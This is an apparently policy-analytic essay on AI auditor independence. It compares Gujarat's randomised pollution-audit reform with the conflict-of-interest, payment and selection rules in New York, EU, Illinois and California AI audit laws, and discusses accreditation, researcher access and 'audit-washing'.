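AI audits create much the same incentives. A company that buys one wants a good result, can compare prices, and rarely has the work repeated by anyone else. A very low price is a warning sign for AI audits too, since it can't cover the cost of interviewing staff and tracing records.

Some AI audits would also be easy to back-check. If an auditor reports that a hiring program has an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, a second auditor can recalculate it. But the second auditor would need to get the applicants' records directly from the employer or vendor, just as the engineering colleges in Gujarat took their own samples. An auditor who reused the first auditor's spreadsheet would repeat any dishonest selection of records.

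Many AI harms can't be checked this way. A standard instrument can measure a factory chimney's emissions against a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether a platform has considered the right risks to elections. Nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. For catastrophic risks, a year without a disaster is very weak evidence about whether the auditor was right. The system may also change between two audits, so a different result in the second doesn't prove that the first auditor lied.

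Paying auditors for accuracy is harder still. Gujarat could check each reading against another measurement, but AI auditors also have to answer questions of judgement. If a regulator paid them to agree with a second auditor on those questions, they would have a reason to give whatever answer they thought most auditors would give.

Rechecks and random assignment both work less well in a small market. If a city rechecked 20% of hiring audits at random, an auditor that falsified ten of them would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8^10). At the same rate, a frontier AI auditor with only one client would have a 20% chance, so a regulator would need to recheck frontier audits far more often, perhaps every time. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but frontier AI has only a handful of specialist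 evaluators, and a lottery could assign a biological weapons question to a group that studies deception. A regulator could instead choose from the auditors with the right expertise, which would still take the decision away from the developer.

Finally, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator used them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that filed audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. An honest report that a hiring program has a very low impact ratio would not lead to such a penalty under New York's law.

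### What five laws require

The table compares the independence rules in five laws. The New York column combines Local Law 144 with the city's final rule, and the EU column follows Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Illinois entries come from the act as the General Assembly passed it, and the California entries come from the enacted texts of SB 813 (from GovBuddy) and AB 1405 (from CalMatters).

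| | New York City | EU DSA | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | None that is direct, or indirect and material, in the employer or vendor | No conflicts of interest with the platform or connected companies | Neither party may have one in the other | State must consider whether financial ties affect the auditor's judgement | None likely to impair independence |
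| Fee that depends on the result | No specific rule | Banned | Banned | Banned | No specific rule |
| Other services | Auditor can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool | None on the audited matters for 12 months before and after | No specific rule | No specific rule | Auditor can't audit its own work |
| Employment | No job with the employer or vendor during the audit | Only the general ban on conflicts | No ban, but the report must disclose conflicts | No specific rule | No job-seeking during the audit, and a 12-month wait for some former employees |
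| Rotation | None | After ten consecutive years | None | None | None |
| Who selects the auditor | Employer or vendor | Platform | Developer | Company, from auditors the state has designated | Not specified, but the auditor must be on the state's registry |

The Gujarat reform started by taking the choice of auditor away from the company, which none of the five does. Three ban fees that depend on the result. This prevents a bonus for a clean report, but as Brundage and colleagues warn, an auditor can still expect to lose next year's contract after a critical one.

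The DSA has the strictest rule on the services auditors may provide besides audits. Illinois has no such rule, so a consultancy could perhaps help design a developer's safety controls and audit them later the same year. The developer's opponents could argue that the consulting contract was a financial interest, or that generally accepted auditing standards forbid auditors to review their own work. California's AB 1405 bans this arrangement outright.

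The final version of AB 1405 has weaker limits on job moves between auditors and their clients than an earlier version did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. Under the final law, a person can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as they finish working on the audit. The 12-month wait for people moving from the client to the auditor now applies only to those who, while working for the client, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it.

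One practical argument for looser employment rules is that few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. Some also own shares that are hard to sell while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who recently worked for the client could do a narrow technical task in the audit but not lead it, and that lead auditors should not directly own shares in the client. The audit could then use the former employee's expertise without giving them control of the conclusion.

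Rotating auditors looks less promising. The DSA lets a company keep the same auditor for ten years. Gujarat's old system allowed only three, and auditors still filed false reports. A new auditor has the same incentives as the old one if the client chooses both. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence from accounting. Changing the partner in charge brought few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change.

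### Changing who chooses and pays

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. Public inspections of US nursing homes already work this way. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose well, and it might favour an auditor who won't embarrass it. Gujarat's software reduces that risk by giving officials no say in which auditor a factory gets.

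Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and an industry-wide levy. An insurer that covers a developer's losses wants to know how large they might be, so it has a reason to pay for accurate audits. However, it cares mainly about harms that lead to claims. It might want a thorough audit of a model's cybersecurity but have little interest in whether a hiring program treats people with career breaks unfairly, unless those people are likely to sue.

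Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend a particular payment model because there was so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. Illinois and California have since passed three laws on AI auditors, and all three leave the client paying the auditor. SB 813 explicitly lets auditors accept reasonable market rates from the companies they assess. Illinois could keep its current audit and still change how the auditor is paid, for example by collecting the fee from developers and paying the auditor itself.

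### Checking the auditors

Even when a company chooses its own auditor, someone else can decide which auditors are eligible. Raji and colleagues compared thirteen audit systems, from organic food labels to clinical trials. In every system where the client chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. New York, Illinois and the EU's platform audits don't follow that pattern. California's voluntary scheme under SB 813 comes closest to it.

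Accreditation would probably help most if it came with training. In one study of food safety, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The evidence for government licences is weaker, and several studies found that stricter licensing didn't produce better accountants. Licences also reduce the number of people who can do the work, which would be a problem in a field already short of auditors. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body, with a public oversight board that could discipline auditors, set rules on rotation and stop them from selling other services to clients.

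One study found that the PCAOB's inspections of accounting firms raised quality partly by driving weaker firms out of the market. Such inspections suit AI better than Gujarat's back-checks do, because an inspector can read the auditor's file and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without measuring the harm again. Illinois makes this difficult by letting developers restrict note-taking and copying.

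California's two laws create some oversight of auditors, but neither requires routine inspections of their work. Under AB 1405, as CalMatters reproduces it, investigations depend on complaints. A client is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, so the most likely source of complaints is the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation if they report misconduct. New York's experience suggests that regular inspections would find more than complaints do.

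### Researchers who don't work for the company

Journalists and academics can check a system without being paid by the company that made it, but the company can still obstruct them. Raji and colleagues describe how Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch reported legal threats over its research on Instagram. The face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

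Raji and colleagues propose legally protecting auditors who follow professional standards and giving vetted auditors access to company systems. An oversight board could approve the auditors and the questions they may investigate. Companies wouldn't have to hand over their models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests face recognition software through an interface that lets companies keep their models secret. Raji and colleagues want access for journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics, who may prefer questions that lead to publishable papers over those that matter most to the people affected.

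NIST's face recognition testing also shows that an examiner with no commercial ties can miss a serious fault by not looking for it. NIST tested these systems for years without measuring differences between racial groups. After *Gender Shades* drew attention to the problem, NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

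*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, similarly warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An effective system therefore has to examine the right risks and harms as well as keep the assessor independent. The centre gives the example of New York's hiring law, whose scope seems too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

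### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

In a German Marshall Fund paper, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu describe a problem they call "audit-washing", in which a company pays for an inadequate audit and uses the result to reassure customers and regulators about a product that still causes harm. Without the audit, people might have been more suspicious and asked for better evidence. The company can also use the audit as an excuse, by saying that it did what was expected.

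The Gujarat case supports part of this argument. The old audits produced false readings on a large scale, and the regulator had largely stopped using them. But the regulator knew the audits were unreliable, so it probably wasn't misled. Audit-washing is more dangerous when readers can't tell a good audit from a bad one, which is often the case with AI audits.

But outsiders often find faults even when their position is compromised, as Goodman and Trehu's own main example shows. Facebook commissioned its civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer. In their final report, in July 2020, they called Facebook's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights" and criticised the company's handling of hate speech and election misinformation.

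Goodman and Trehu acknowledge that the auditors were independent but doubt how much the audit achieved. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nobody could make it adopt them all. This is a good criticism of the lack of enforcement, but it doesn't show that the public would have been better off without the report, which at least let civil rights groups quote Facebook's own auditors against the company.

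Both sides can be right because a paid auditor's criticism is more credible than its approval. An auditor risks losing a client by reporting a fault, so it probably has solid evidence when it does, as FTI seems to have had when X couldn't produce its data risk assessment. A clean report doesn't carry that risk, so it deserves more suspicion, especially if the auditor doesn't say what it examined. Legislators could make clean reports easier to judge by requiring companies to publish the audit fee, any other payments to the auditor, and their reason for replacing an auditor whenever they do so.
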